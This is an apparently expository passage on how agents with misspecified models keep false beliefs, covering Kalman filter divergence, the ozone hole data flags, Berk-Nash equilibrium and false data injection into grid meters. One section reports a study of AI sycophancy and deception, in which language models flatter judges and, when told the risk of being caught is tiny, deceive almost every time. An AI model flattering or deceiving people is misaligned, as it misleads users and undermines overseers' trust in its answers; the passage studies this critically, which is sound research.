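The result is different when two hypotheses are equally good. If the model allows only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads, both are equally far from a fair coin, but the agent usually comes to favor one strongly. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which tends to move further from zero as the tosses continue. After 10,000 tosses, the odds are more extreme than 100 to 1 in favor of one hypothesis or the other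 about nine times in ten, though later tosses can reverse them. Berk noted that a belief confined to several equally good hypotheses need not settle among them.

If the tied hypotheses make identical predictions, the data cannot separate them, but Bayes' rule may still favour one. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, analyses models with a continuous range of hypotheses, where an agent can explain the same facts in several ways. A worker whose career has stalled might have no ability, which requires one exact coincidence, or might have real ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel, which requires two. Both explanations fit the facts perfectly, yet the worker's belief concentrates on having no ability. Jin shows that belief concentrates on explanations that need fewer coincidences and fit better when each coincidence is only approximate.

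All these results assume that the agent's actions don't affect its readings. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) covers the case where the agent's actions help produce the readings, so the best-fitting hypothesis can depend on what the agent does.

### A rising tank and the Kalman filter

The same failure can happen with the tank. Suppose the water stands at 100 cm at the first reading and rises by 1 cm between readings. The gauge is working properly, with its usual random error of 4 cm. The operator assumes that the inflow and outflow are equal and the level is therefore constant. Averaging all the readings is the right procedure for a constant level, so the operator does that.

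At the hundredth reading the water stands at 199 cm, 1 cm below the rim. The average of the hundred levels is 149.5 cm, so the estimate is 49.5 cm too low. The operator would report a standard error of 4/√100, or 0.4 cm, but the estimate is off by more than 120 times that amount.

The average can also be computed one reading at a time. The new estimate is the old one plus 1/*N* of the residual, where *N* is the number of readings so far. At the hundredth reading the estimate is about 149 cm and the gauge shows about 199, a residual of 50 cm. The operator raises the estimate by one hundredth of that, half a centimetre, while the water has risen a whole centimetre. The readings clearly show the rise, but the operator's rule gives each new one almost no weight.

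The *Kalman filter*, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced in 1960 and NASA used to navigate the Apollo spacecraft, generalises this procedure. It keeps an estimate and a variance *V* that represents its uncertainty. For the tank, with a gauge error variance *R* of 16 cm², each cycle has four steps:

1. The filter predicts the next level, here the same as the last one, and adds a quantity *W* to *V*. This *process noise* is the variance of the random change that the model allows between readings.
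2. It computes the gain, *K* = *V*/(*V* + *R*).
3. It moves the estimate by *K* times the residual.
4. It multiplies *V* by 1 − *K*, because the reading has reduced the uncertainty.

With *W* = 0, the gain is 1/*N* and the filter reproduces the operator's average. As the variance shrinks towards zero, so does the gain, and the filter gradually stops responding to the gauge. The error grows while the filter's stated uncertainty remains small, which engineers call *divergence*. A larger *W* keeps the gain from vanishing. The next table shows the long-run results if the water rises steadily by 1 cm per reading.

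| Assumed random change between readings (√*W*) | Gain | Lag behind the true level | Stated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls towards 0 | Grows by 0.5 cm per reading | Falls towards 0 |
| 0.1 cm | 0.025 | 39.5 cm | 0.6 cm |
| 1 cm | 0.22 | 3.5 cm | 1.9 cm |
| 10 cm | 0.88 | 0.1 cm | 3.7 cm |

Assuming a change of 0.1 cm is nearly as bad as assuming none. Assuming 10 cm almost eliminates the lag, but the estimate is hardly steadier than a single reading. A setting near 1 cm is a reasonable compromise for this tank, though choosing it would require the operator to know roughly how fast the water rises.

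*Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) showed that under some conditions the errors can grow without limit, and that assuming more process noise does not always correct this. In the tank, the lag is proportional to how fast the water rises. If the inflow keeps increasing until the water rises by 10 cm per reading, a filter that assumes 1 cm of random change lags by 35 cm instead of 3.5 cm.

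A better correction is to add the missing quantity to the model. A filter that estimates the speed of the rise as well as the level can follow a steady rise without a lasting lag. *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2018), a NASA handbook, similarly recommends that spacecraft filters estimate sensor biases and allow for accelerations that the equations of motion leave out. For quantities that the readings cannot determine, the handbook describes a method from the 1960s in which the filter accounts for the uncertainty about a quantity without estimating the quantity itself. Ignoring that uncertainty makes the filter overconfident, which engineers sometimes call "filter smugness".

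Overconfidence is particularly dangerous if the filter also rejects surprising readings. Many filters compare each residual with the spread that the model predicts and discard readings too far outside it. Suppose the constant-level filter discards any reading more than three standard deviations (about 12 cm) from its prediction. The expected residual reaches 12 cm at about the twenty-fourth reading. From then on the filter rejects most readings, and soon nearly all of them, so its estimate stalls at roughly 112 cm while the water rises to 199 cm. Without the test, the estimate would have reached 149.5 cm.

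Carpenter and D'Souza consider such tests essential for spacecraft filters, because these filters approximate curved relationships with straight lines, and a very large residual can push them outside the range where the approximation works. They also recommend that operators be able to override the test and force the filter to accept a type of measurement. If a filter starts rejecting readings because its stated uncertainty is too small, operators may be able to reset the uncertainty and keep the estimate. According to the handbook, NASA has never attributed a failure to these filters in well over a hundred Space Shuttle missions and dozens of others. Every one of those filters used an approximate model, so a filter can work despite errors in its model if engineers expect them and tune for them.

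### The Antarctic ozone hole

The best-known story of a computer rejecting accurate readings concerns the ozone layer. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Halley Bay station had fallen sharply. NASA satellites had been measuring ozone over Antarctica for years. According to the popular explanation, given in Time's *The Heat Is On*, NASA had programmed its computers to dismiss as suspicious any data showing a drop of 30% or more, and its scientists found the ozone hole in their records only after the British announcement.

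NASA launched the Nimbus-7 satellite in 1978 with two instruments that measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere. To infer the amount of ozone from that light, an algorithm needs assumptions about how ozone varies with height. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the algorithm used 21 standard profiles based on earlier measurements, with total ozone between 200 and 650 Dobson units. (One Dobson unit is a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure.) The algorithm could not reliably process values far outside that range, so the software flagged them. The instruments were working, but none of the profiles had as little ozone as the real atmosphere.

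The software actually kept the flagged values. Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's Ozone Processing Team, corrected the story in a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990). The satellite's mapping instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and some were bound to be bad, so the software marked any value below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong. Ozone first fell below that threshold in October 1983, which also counts against the claim that NASA overlooked several years of rejected readings. McPeters traced the myth to a colleague who had not been directly involved in processing the data and who answered a question about it incorrectly on television.

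Because data processing ran about nine months late, the team reached the October 1983 readings only in mid-1984. (Bhartia and McPeters give June, while McPeters's earlier letter gives July.) They noticed a sudden increase in flags and first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design lifetime. After ruling out a malfunction, they compared its readings with those of a trusted ground station at the South Pole. The station's readings were a normal 300 Dobson units, while the satellite's were below 180. The station's observers had used the wrong wavelengths, and they later retracted their data.

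Good South Pole readings from October 1984 then agreed with the satellite. In December 1984 the team submitted a conference abstract about the low values, five months before the British paper appeared, but they did not present the results until August 1985. The flags worked as intended, but the algorithm's wrong model made the readings look suspect, and an instrument failure on the ground delayed the correction.

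McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own team, but the dated abstract supports their main claim. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, reviews the evidence and mostly blames poor communication between research groups. One of Farman's co-authors wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm low ozone at Halley Bay, but the letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data. Farman was less forgiving. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on the article, he recalled that the software had flagged something like 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. He thought the software should have reported how much data it was setting aside. The abstract suggests that somebody did look, but his remedy is still sensible, because a few rejected readings may be noise but a sudden rise in their proportion is evidence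 about the model or the instrument.

### Predictive checks and more hypotheses

Farman suggests a simple *predictive check*, which compares the data with the model's predictions. It can reveal that every available hypothesis is bad, which comparing the hypotheses with each other cannot do. In the coin example, an agent convinced that the probability of heads is 0.6 should expect about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of 15.5. If it gets 500, more than six standard deviations away, it should suspect its model. In the tank example, a long run of positive residuals should raise the same suspicion, even if each one is small enough to pass the filter's test.

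An agent can become confident in a wrong model before predictive checks expose it. After 100 tosses the agent expects 60 heads and typically sees 50, which is only two standard deviations below. Many people would dismiss that gap as chance, although the odds in favour of 0.6 are already near 800 to 1. Checks also miss whatever they do not measure. If a machine strictly alternates heads and tails, a fair-coin model predicts the total number of heads very well, and only a check on the order of the tosses would reveal the pattern.

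Once a check fails, the agent can add hypotheses. NASA's team extrapolated from the profiles with 200 and 250 Dobson units to create profiles with less ozone. Later balloon measurements showed that the new profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but the profiles were close enough that the resulting errors in total ozone were not large.

It can also help to include unlikely hypotheses from the start. Suppose the agent watching the coin had included 0.5 but considered it only a thousandth as probable as 0.6. The odds between them would typically be even after about 340 tosses, and around 700,000 to 1 in favour of 0.5 after 1,000. Including the unlikely hypothesis has little downside. But the agent has to think of the right possibility, and a very large set of hypotheses causes problems because many of them will fit the noise in the data.

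In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017), Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen simulated regression problems in which the model assumed the same amount of noise at every data point, when in fact some points were noisy and others were not. As the data accumulated, Bayes' rule put the probability on increasingly complicated and increasingly bad hypotheses. This is consistent with Berk's theorem, which holds only under certain conditions and describes the limit of unlimited data.

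Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the problem to the difference between a single hypothesis and a mixture of hypotheses. In the coin example, a mixture that puts two-thirds of its weight on 0.6 and one-third on 0.3 predicts heads with probability 0.5, so its divergence is zero even though both hypotheses are false. Similarly, a Bayesian agent's average predictions can be much better than those of the individual hypotheses, and these good predictions can sustain the agent's belief in bad hypotheses.

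### Slower updating

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to give the data less weight. In *tempered* updating, the agent raises the probability of each reading to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

P(*s* | *o*) ∝ P(*o* | *s*)^η × P(*s*)

With η = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and with η = 0 the agent ignores the reading. Their SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. In their simulations it tended to choose small values when the problem arose, and the results were encouraging.

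Tempering would not help much with the coin, because it would only delay the agent's false certainty. With η = ¼, the typical odds after 100 tosses are about 5 to 1 instead of 800 to 1, but they reach 800 to 1 after 400 tosses. In the regression problems, starting probabilities that favour simple hypotheses can restrain the fitting of noise, and tempering gives those probabilities more influence relative to the data. The starting probabilities in the coin example provide no such restraint.

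A different form of caution does change where the coin-watcher ends up. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, which they revised in 2025, study an agent that computes the ordinary Bayesian update and then moves only part of the way towards it:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

Suppose the agent starts at 50% for each hypothesis and sees a head. Bayes' rule would raise the probability of 0.6 to 66.7%. With γ = 0.1, the agent moves a tenth of the way, to 51.7%. Bervoets and colleagues prove that if γ shrinks at a suitable rate, such as 1/*n* after *n* tosses, the agent's predictions approach those of the best *mixture* of its hypotheses. For the coin, the agent's belief converges to two-thirds on 0.6 and one-third on 0.3, so its predicted probability of heads converges to 0.5, while an ordinary Bayesian agent keeps predicting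 0.6.

They also apply the result to an agent who believes that diet and sleep affect health independently, when in fact diet also affects sleep. No single hypothesis in the agent's model allows diet and sleep to be correlated, but a mixture of hypotheses can, so the cautious agent learns to predict correctly. Underreacting is not enough by itself, since Bervoets and colleagues show that a power-weighted version of Bayes' rule, which also underreacts, has the same limits as the ordinary rule.

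The theorem assumes that the readings are independent draws from a fixed process, that there are finitely many hypotheses and possible readings, and that no hypothesis rules out any of those readings. The weights γ must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. If γ stays constant, the belief keeps fluctuating, although for small γ it is near the best mixture most of the time.

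Predictions become correct only if some mixture of the hypotheses matches the truth. If the coin came up heads 80% of the time, the best mixture of 0.3 and 0.6 would be 0.6 alone, and the cautious agent would do no better than the ordinary one. An agent can also predict correctly and still be wrong about the coin. The agent watching the fair coin still assigns a probability of one-third to a bias of 0.3 and two-thirds to a bias of 0.6, though the coin has neither bias. These beliefs may be good enough for betting on the next toss, but not for deciding whether to accuse the coin's owner of cheating.

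The rising tank does not meet the requirement that the process stay the same. The operator who averages all the readings already gives each new one a weight of 1/*N*, and the estimate lags because that weight keeps shrinking. Moving only part of the way towards each update would increase the lag. Reacting less as the tosses accumulate helps the agent watching the coin, but the operator needs to keep reacting to new readings because the water is still rising.

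## Why do false beliefs persist when the agent acts on them?

Suppose the tank operator believes that opening the drain valve more than halfway sucks weed into the grate and blocks it. The belief is false, but it keeps the operator from ever opening the valve past half. The drain runs clear every day, which is what the belief predicts for a half-open valve, so no reading ever counts against it. The agent watching the coin could not influence the tosses, but the operator's actions help determine what the gauge shows, so a false belief can lead to actions whose results agree with it.

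### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo define a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* as a way of acting and a belief that support each other. To find out whether a single agent's way of acting qualifies, one can proceed as follows:

1. Fix how often the agent takes each action.
2. For each hypothesis in the agent's model, compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its predictions and the true process under each action.
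3. Average these divergences, weighting each action by how often the agent takes it. Actions the agent never takes have no weight.
4. Put all the agent's probability on the hypothesis (or hypotheses) with the lowest average.
5. Check that an agent with this belief would choose to act in the way fixed at the start.

A Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, requires correct beliefs at step 4, whereas a Berk-Nash equilibrium only requires a belief that fits better than the alternatives the agent considers. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

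In their numerical example, a monopolist with no costs can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price is much better, with average revenue of 68 rather than 20. The monopolist assumes that sales equal *a* − *b* × price, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The true values, 42 and 4, are outside those ranges.

Always charging 10 is not an equilibrium. The hypotheses that correctly predict sales of 2 at that price, such as *a* = 37 and *b* = 3.5, also predict sales of 30 at the low price. That would bring in 60 instead of 20, so the monopolist would cut the price. Always charging 2 is not an equilibrium either. The only hypothesis that predicts sales of 34 at that price is *a* = 40 and *b* = 3, which also predicts sales of 10 at the high price. That would bring in 100 instead of 68, so the monopolist would raise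 the price.

In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 on 35 occasions out of 36 and 10 on the other. The best-fitting hypothesis is then *a* = 40 and *b* = 10/3. It predicts revenue of 66.7 at either price, so the monopolist has no reason to prefer one. Actual revenue also averages 66.7, so a monopolist who checked only total revenue would find nothing wrong. Checking each price separately would quickly reveal the error, because the model predicts sales of 6.7 at the high price and the monopolist sells 2.

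In another of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student's performance, then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent and the feedback has no effect. If the instructor praises above-average performances and criticises the rest, students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average after criticism and get worse by 0.8 after praise, because unusual performances tend to be followed by ordinary ones. An instructor who overlooks this concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and so becomes stricter. If the instructor now praises only performances more than one standard deviation above average, the apparent advantage of criticism over praise grows from 1.6 to 1.8 standard deviations. In equilibrium, the instructor criticises even some good performances.

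### The overconfident worker

In 2018 the economists Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack described a spiral in which an overconfident person blames disappointing results on circumstances, changes course because of it, and gets worse results that seem to confirm the blame. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, gives a small example adapted from their later work. A worker's output is

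(effort + ability) × return to effort

plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The worker's payoff is the output minus half the square of the effort, so the best effort equals the return to effort. The true ability is 1 and the true return is 2. The worker should therefore choose an effort of 2, which gives an average output of 6 and a payoff of 4. But the worker is certain of having an ability of 3, and treats only the return to effort as unknown.

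Ba allows only whole numbers for effort and the return. In the next table, both can take any value, which shows the spiral in smaller steps. The table also assumes that the worker judges the return from average output at the latest effort level.

| Effort | Output the worker expects | Output the worker gets | Return that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 5.04 | 4.4 | 1.05 |
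| 1.05 | 4.24 | 4.10 | 1.01 |
| 1 (the limit) | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The worker starts with the right effort and the right idea of the return, and is disappointed only because they overestimate their own ability. They blame the return and put in less effort, which lowers output and makes the return look even worse. Once effort falls to 1, expected and actual output match exactly, so the worker's results no longer give any reason to suspect a mistake, even though the payoff has fallen to 3.5.

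With underconfidence, the worker's corrections partly cancel each other. If the same worker believes their ability is 0, an output of 6 suggests a return of 3. Raising effort to 3 gives an output of 8, which suggests a return of 2.67, so the worker reduces effort again. Effort settles at about 2.73. Ba finds that overconfidence is more likely than underconfidence to persist when a person considers alternatives, and attributes this to the difference in feedback.

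### When a rival model displaces a false one

Suppose a colleague suggests to the worker that the worker's own ability might be the problem. Ba studies an agent who acts on one model while keeping a rival in mind. In each period, the agent compares how probable all the results so far are under each model. The agent switches if the results are more than a set number of times as probable under the rival, such as five.

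A false model can survive against every possible rival, including the truth, if and only if it has an equilibrium where its predictions perfectly match the results of the agent's actions, and the agent's behaviour has some chance of settling there for good. Economists call an equilibrium *self-confirming* when the predictions match in this way. The worker's effort of 1 is an example. The colleague's model, with an ability of 1 and a return of 2, also predicts an output of 4 at that effort, so further results there do not favour either model. The monopolist's model has no self-confirming equilibrium, and a monopolist who compared it with a correct rival would not keep it for good.

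Whether a belief survives against all rivals also depends on the agent's initial probabilities. Ba proves that the agent must initially give the hypotheses that hold in such equilibria a total probability of at least one divided by the switching factor, which is 20% for a factor of five and 80% for a factor of 1.25. If the agent starts below this minimum, there is some rival it will keep returning to. Ba concludes that anyone who wants to change a decision-maker's mind should propose the alternative before the belief becomes entrenched.

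Information that does not depend on the agent's choices can also stop a false belief from persisting. In a variant of the example, a supervisor sends the worker regular unbiased reviews that reflect ability and not effort. The overconfident model then has no self-confirming equilibrium. Investors who are extremely pessimistic about the stock market get no such information if they stay out and learn only from their own returns. Ba finds that their pessimism is more likely to last than extreme optimism, because optimists trade and gradually discover what the market is like.

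### A correct model is not enough

A worker who treated both ability and the return to effort as unknown might seem safe. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, show that such an agent usually fails to learn the truth as well. Their agent knows that

*y* = α + β*x* + noise

and has to learn α and β while choosing *x*. In their main example, *x* is an advertising budget, *y* is sales, α is what the firm would sell without advertising, and β is the return to advertising. The agent's starting probabilities spread over all values of α and β, so they include the truth.

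If the firm always chooses the same *x*, it can learn only the sum α + β*x* from its sales. Every pair of estimates (*a*, *b*) with the same *a* + *bx* fits equally well. Suppose α and β are both 10 and the firm spends 8, so sales average 90. The estimates *a* = 26 and *b* = 8 also give 90. If the firm's payoff is sales minus *x*²/2, the budget that seems best to it is *b*. A firm with these false estimates therefore spends 8, sells the 90 it expects on average and has no reason to change. Its average payoff is 58, but it would be 60 with a budget of 10.

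In practice the budget would not stay exactly constant. Noise in the sales figures changes the estimates, the estimates change the budget, and data from two different budgets are enough in principle to separate α from β. The difficulty is that the variation fades too quickly. Let *D* be the gap between the next budget and the average of past ones, and let *V* be the precision of the estimate of β, meaning one divided by its variance. Each period adds roughly *D*² to *V*. It also changes the estimate of β by about *D*/*V* times the noise, so a small gap produces a small revision and a small change in the budget. For this firm, the next gap is approximately

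(1 + noise/*V*) × *D*

The multiplier averages one, but multiplying by it repeatedly usually shrinks the gap. If the multiplier were 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half, multiplying once by each would leave 0.75 of the original gap. This shrinking gets weaker as *V* grows, and most of the proof shows that the gap still shrinks fast enough to keep the total information finite.

The theorem requires normally distributed noise and starting beliefs, and a smooth rule for turning beliefs into actions. The rule must also satisfy *transversality*, which means that the action changes when the agent revises its estimate of β in a way that leaves the predicted outcome at the current action the same. Under these conditions, for almost every true α and β, the agent's estimate of β converges to a wrong value with probability one. Kaji and colleagues also show that an agent that starts sufficiently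 sure of estimates near a false equilibrium will probably stay near it, even though it never rules out the truth. This result removes an important restriction in the work of Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, who had assumed that a person could not revise their view of their own ability.

Although the agent's estimate of β reaches a wrong value with probability one, its uncertainty about β does not shrink to zero, and if its starting probabilities were reasonable, the remaining uncertainty is justified. Its picture is more incomplete than false. It loses money because it acts on its best estimate and stops collecting the data that would improve it. The agent that starts out sure of a false equilibrium is in a worse position.

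Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 advertisers who started with the same beliefs, centred on the true values. After 5,000 periods their estimates had practically stopped moving, and 56% of the advertisers overestimated what they would sell without advertising while 44% underestimated it. Only the noise in their sales had differed, so overconfidence can develop in agents that did not start with it.

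An agent can avoid getting stuck with a false belief if it always chooses *x* to bring the predicted outcome to a fixed target. This rule violates transversality, since a revision that leaves the prediction unchanged also leaves the action unchanged. The gap then shrinks slowly enough for small corrections to keep providing information. For one such rule, Kaji and colleagues prove that an agent starting near the truth learns it with probability close to one. An operator who keeps adjusting a valve to hold a target level may therefore learn more about the valve than one who weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each adjustment.

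### Treating one's own choice as evidence

The agents so far learn from the results of their actions, but an agent can also mistakenly treat its own choice of action as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A sequence model, the type of program behind today's language models, learns from records of the expert to predict which box the expert opens and what is inside. The records do not include what the expert was told.

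The predictions are correct as long as the expert chooses. Before the choice, each box has a probability of one half of containing the prize. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Suppose the program has to act in the expert's place. It does not know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, the same calculation makes it certain of finding the prize, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

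The repair is to treat the agent's own action as an *intervention*, which Judea Pearl's theory of causation writes as do(*a*). The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the program's choice does not, so the program has to leave out the factor for how probable the choice was in each case. Then

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = P(prize in 1) = ½

and the program predicts a prize with probability one half. It can still learn from what it finds in the box.

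The error gets worse if the agent acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues also consider five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the agent picks machine 3 at random and treats this as the expert's choice. The probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 60%. If the machine then pays nothing, the probability falls only to 33%, still above the initial 20%. If the agent instead treats its choice as an intervention, the probability falls from 20% to about 8%.

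Each play of machine 3 multiplies its odds relative to any other machine by six, and a failure to pay divides them by only three. A losing play therefore doubles the odds, so the program can become surer of a machine that never pays. In three sample runs of 20 plays each, the uncorrected program found the best machine once and mostly repeated a bad one in the other two, playing it 19 times in one of them. The corrected program ended up mainly playing the best machine in all three. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the error occurs, but the arithmetic is enough to show how it happens.

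A language model faces the same problem when it predicts the next sentence from text that includes its own earlier sentences. If it treats those sentences as the words of someone who knew the facts, it counts a detail it invented as evidence that the detail is true. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the other information is enough to determine the hidden facts, but the error is harder to correct when it isn't. Their training method needs an expert who can say what they would have done in situations that the program's own choices created. Recorded demonstrations don't provide that, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem.

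### Flattery and deception in AI systems

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies Berk-Nash equilibrium to *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. In the paper's setup, a system chooses between a flattering and an honest answer, and a human or an automated judge approves or disapproves. In the system's model, which has a single parameter θ, the judge approves of flattery with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so the model cannot represent a judge who usually approves of both.

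Suppose the judge actually approves 70% of flattering answers and 90% of honest ones. A system that always flatters estimates θ at 0.7 and infers that honesty would win approval only 30% of the time, so it keeps flattering. A system that is always honest infers that flattery would win approval only 10% of the time, so it stays honest. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can last if the judge approves honest answers more than half the time and flattering ones less than half. If the judge approves both less than half the time, giving either kind of answer makes the other kind look better, so the system alternates between them.

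The theorem is sound for a system with this model, but Xu and colleagues assume the model rather than derive it from how developers train AI systems. They compare this system with an agent that already knows both approval rates and so always picks the better answer. An agent with two separate parameters could also keep flattering if it never tried honesty, so missing data explains part of what they attribute to the wrong model.

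In a second theorem, an agent gets a reward of 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for deception that someone catches. Deception therefore has the higher expected reward when the chance of getting caught is below 45%. An agent whose model allows only probabilities below 45% will keep deceiving however often it gets caught, while one whose model allows only higher probabilities will never start.

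The evidence comes from experiments by Xu and colleagues on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. They gave each model the last ten choices and outcomes to read before it chose again, and did not retrain it. In the sycophancy test, the models were reliably honest in the predicted region, and switched answers most often when the judge usually disapproved of both. This fits the theorem, but an agent that repeated any answer that had just won approval and switched after disapproval would behave in a broadly similar way.

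In the deception test, Xu and colleagues used written instructions to set the models' beliefs about the risk of getting caught. Models instructed to think the risk was tiny deceived almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught. The result shows how strongly instructions can outweigh feedback in these models. It is not evidence that training produces such beliefs, and it does not support the paper's description of sycophancy and deception as "structural necessities".

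### Varying the action deliberately

Since acting in one way can hide a mistake, an agent can try to uncover it by acting differently from time to time. The overconfident worker could try an effort of 2 again. In Ba's whole-number version, the worker, whose belief has settled, expects this effort to produce an output of 5, and the actual average is 6. After ten periods at this effort, the evidence would typically favour the colleague's model by about 150 to 1. However, the worker has little incentive to try, because they believe the extra effort would reduce the payoff from 3.5 to 3, when it would really raise it to 4.

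The cost of information can be calculated for the advertiser. Moving the budget up or down by *d*, equally often in each direction, costs *d*²/2 per period on average. If the firm has long kept to one budget, each such period also adds about *d*² to the precision of the estimated return. Each unit of precision therefore costs half a unit of payoff, whether the firm makes a few large changes or many small ones. Reducing the standard error of the estimated return to 0.1 takes a precision of 100 and costs about 50, less than the firm earns in one period. A firm stuck at a budget of 8 loses 2 per period, so the experiment would pay for itself in about 25 periods.

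The firm should set the amount of experimentation independently of its current estimates, because those estimates made the variation fade. Kaji and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for agents that look ahead and value information, a case they cover in a companion paper. They suggest that outside data or compulsory experiments could change the outcome. A fixed schedule or a coin toss would serve the same purpose, because neither depends on what the firm believes.

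A common alternative is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. The corrected program in the slot-machine example does this. The method experiments a lot while the agent is uncertain and less as it becomes confident, which works well if the model includes the truth. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyse what happens if it does not. They consider a choice between two actions by an agent with two hypotheses that recommend different ones, such as a firm with one theory that favours a high price and another that favours a low price. There are three possible outcomes:

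- If each theory fits better when the firm follows its advice, the firm eventually settles on one of them, and chance helps decide which.
- If one theory fits better at both prices, the firm settles on that theory.
- If each theory fits worse when the firm follows its advice, the firm switches between the prices forever.

A firm that never stops switching keeps losing money because it charges the worse price part of the time, while one that settles on the wrong theory charges it almost always. Dai and colleagues therefore show that experimenting does not make up for a model that leaves out the truth.

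Some experiments are also too dangerous to run at random times. If the tank operator is right about the weed, opening the valve fully with the water near the rim could cause a flood. The operator can run the same test when the tank is nearly empty, and the worst result is then a blocked grate that takes an hour to clear.

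## Why can falsified readings pass every consistency check?

The failures described so far were all unintentional. Errors from ice in a vane or an outdated flow chart don't depend on how the agent checks its readings, so a sensible check has a fair chance of catching them. An outsider who falsifies readings can find out what the checks are and choose an error that passes. Near Perpignan, the monitoring system missed two frozen vanes because they happened to stop at nearly the same angle, whereas an adversary could make false readings agree on purpose.

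### Three meters

Suppose two pipes feeding the tank join just before they reach it. One meter measures the flow *x* in the first pipe, another the flow *y* in the second, and a third the combined flow *x* + *y*. The true flows are 10 and 20 litres a minute, so, ignoring noise, untampered meters show (10, 20, 30). The operator needs only the first two readings and can check them against the third, which must equal their sum.

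Someone who wants the operator to believe that *x* is 15 changes the first meter. The readings become (15, 20, 30), which do not add up. The operator can tell that something is wrong but not which meter is wrong, because the gap would be the same if the second meter read 5 too high or the third read 5 too low. If they also change the third meter, the readings become (15, 20, 35) and add up again. The table shows what the operator would conclude using least squares, the usual method of reconciling readings that disagree.

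| Readings | Falsified meters | Gap in the sum | Estimated *x* and *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 20, 30) | None | 0 | 10 and 20 |
| (15, 20, 30) | First | 5 | 13.3 and 18.3 |
| (15, 20, 35) | First and third | 0 | 15 and 20 |
| (15, 15, 30) | First and second | 0 | 15 and 15 |

The readings (15, 20, 35) are exactly what accurate meters would show if the first flow really were 15. A consistency check can reject only readings that no possible world state would produce, so it can't reject these. Bayes' rule can help only through the starting probabilities. An operator who knows that the first pipe can't carry more than 12 litres a minute has reason to suspect the readings, but comparing the meters wouldn't reveal that limit.

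Independent faults would rarely pass this check, because the error in the third meter would have to equal the sum of the errors in the other two. A shared cause can produce such a match by accident, but an adversary can calculate the errors needed to pass.

### The general result for power grids

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general version, which they had first published in 2009. A grid's control centre collects readings from meters across the network and uses them to estimate quantities that describe its electrical state. In the simplified linear model that they study, and with the symbols used for the tank,

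*o* = *Hs* + *e*

Here *o* is the list of readings, *s* the list of unknown quantities, *e* the meters' random errors, and *H* a table of numbers that shows how each reading depends on each unknown. For the three flow meters, *H* has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The control centre computes a best estimate *ŝ*, calculates the readings *Hŝ* that the meters should show if that estimate were right, and measures the size of the residuals, ‖*o* − *Hŝ*‖. If this exceeds a threshold, the centre concludes that some readings are bad.

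Now suppose someone adds *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any list of errors they would like the control centre to make. The estimate becomes *ŝ* + *c*, and the new residuals are

(*o* + *Hc*) − *H*(*ŝ* + *c*) = *o* − *Hŝ*

The two *Hc* terms cancel, so the residuals are the same as before the falsification, however large *c* is. A stricter threshold would therefore not help. Power engineers already had methods for finding several bad readings that mask one another, but Liu and colleagues point out that those methods relied on the same residual test to detect that anything was wrong.

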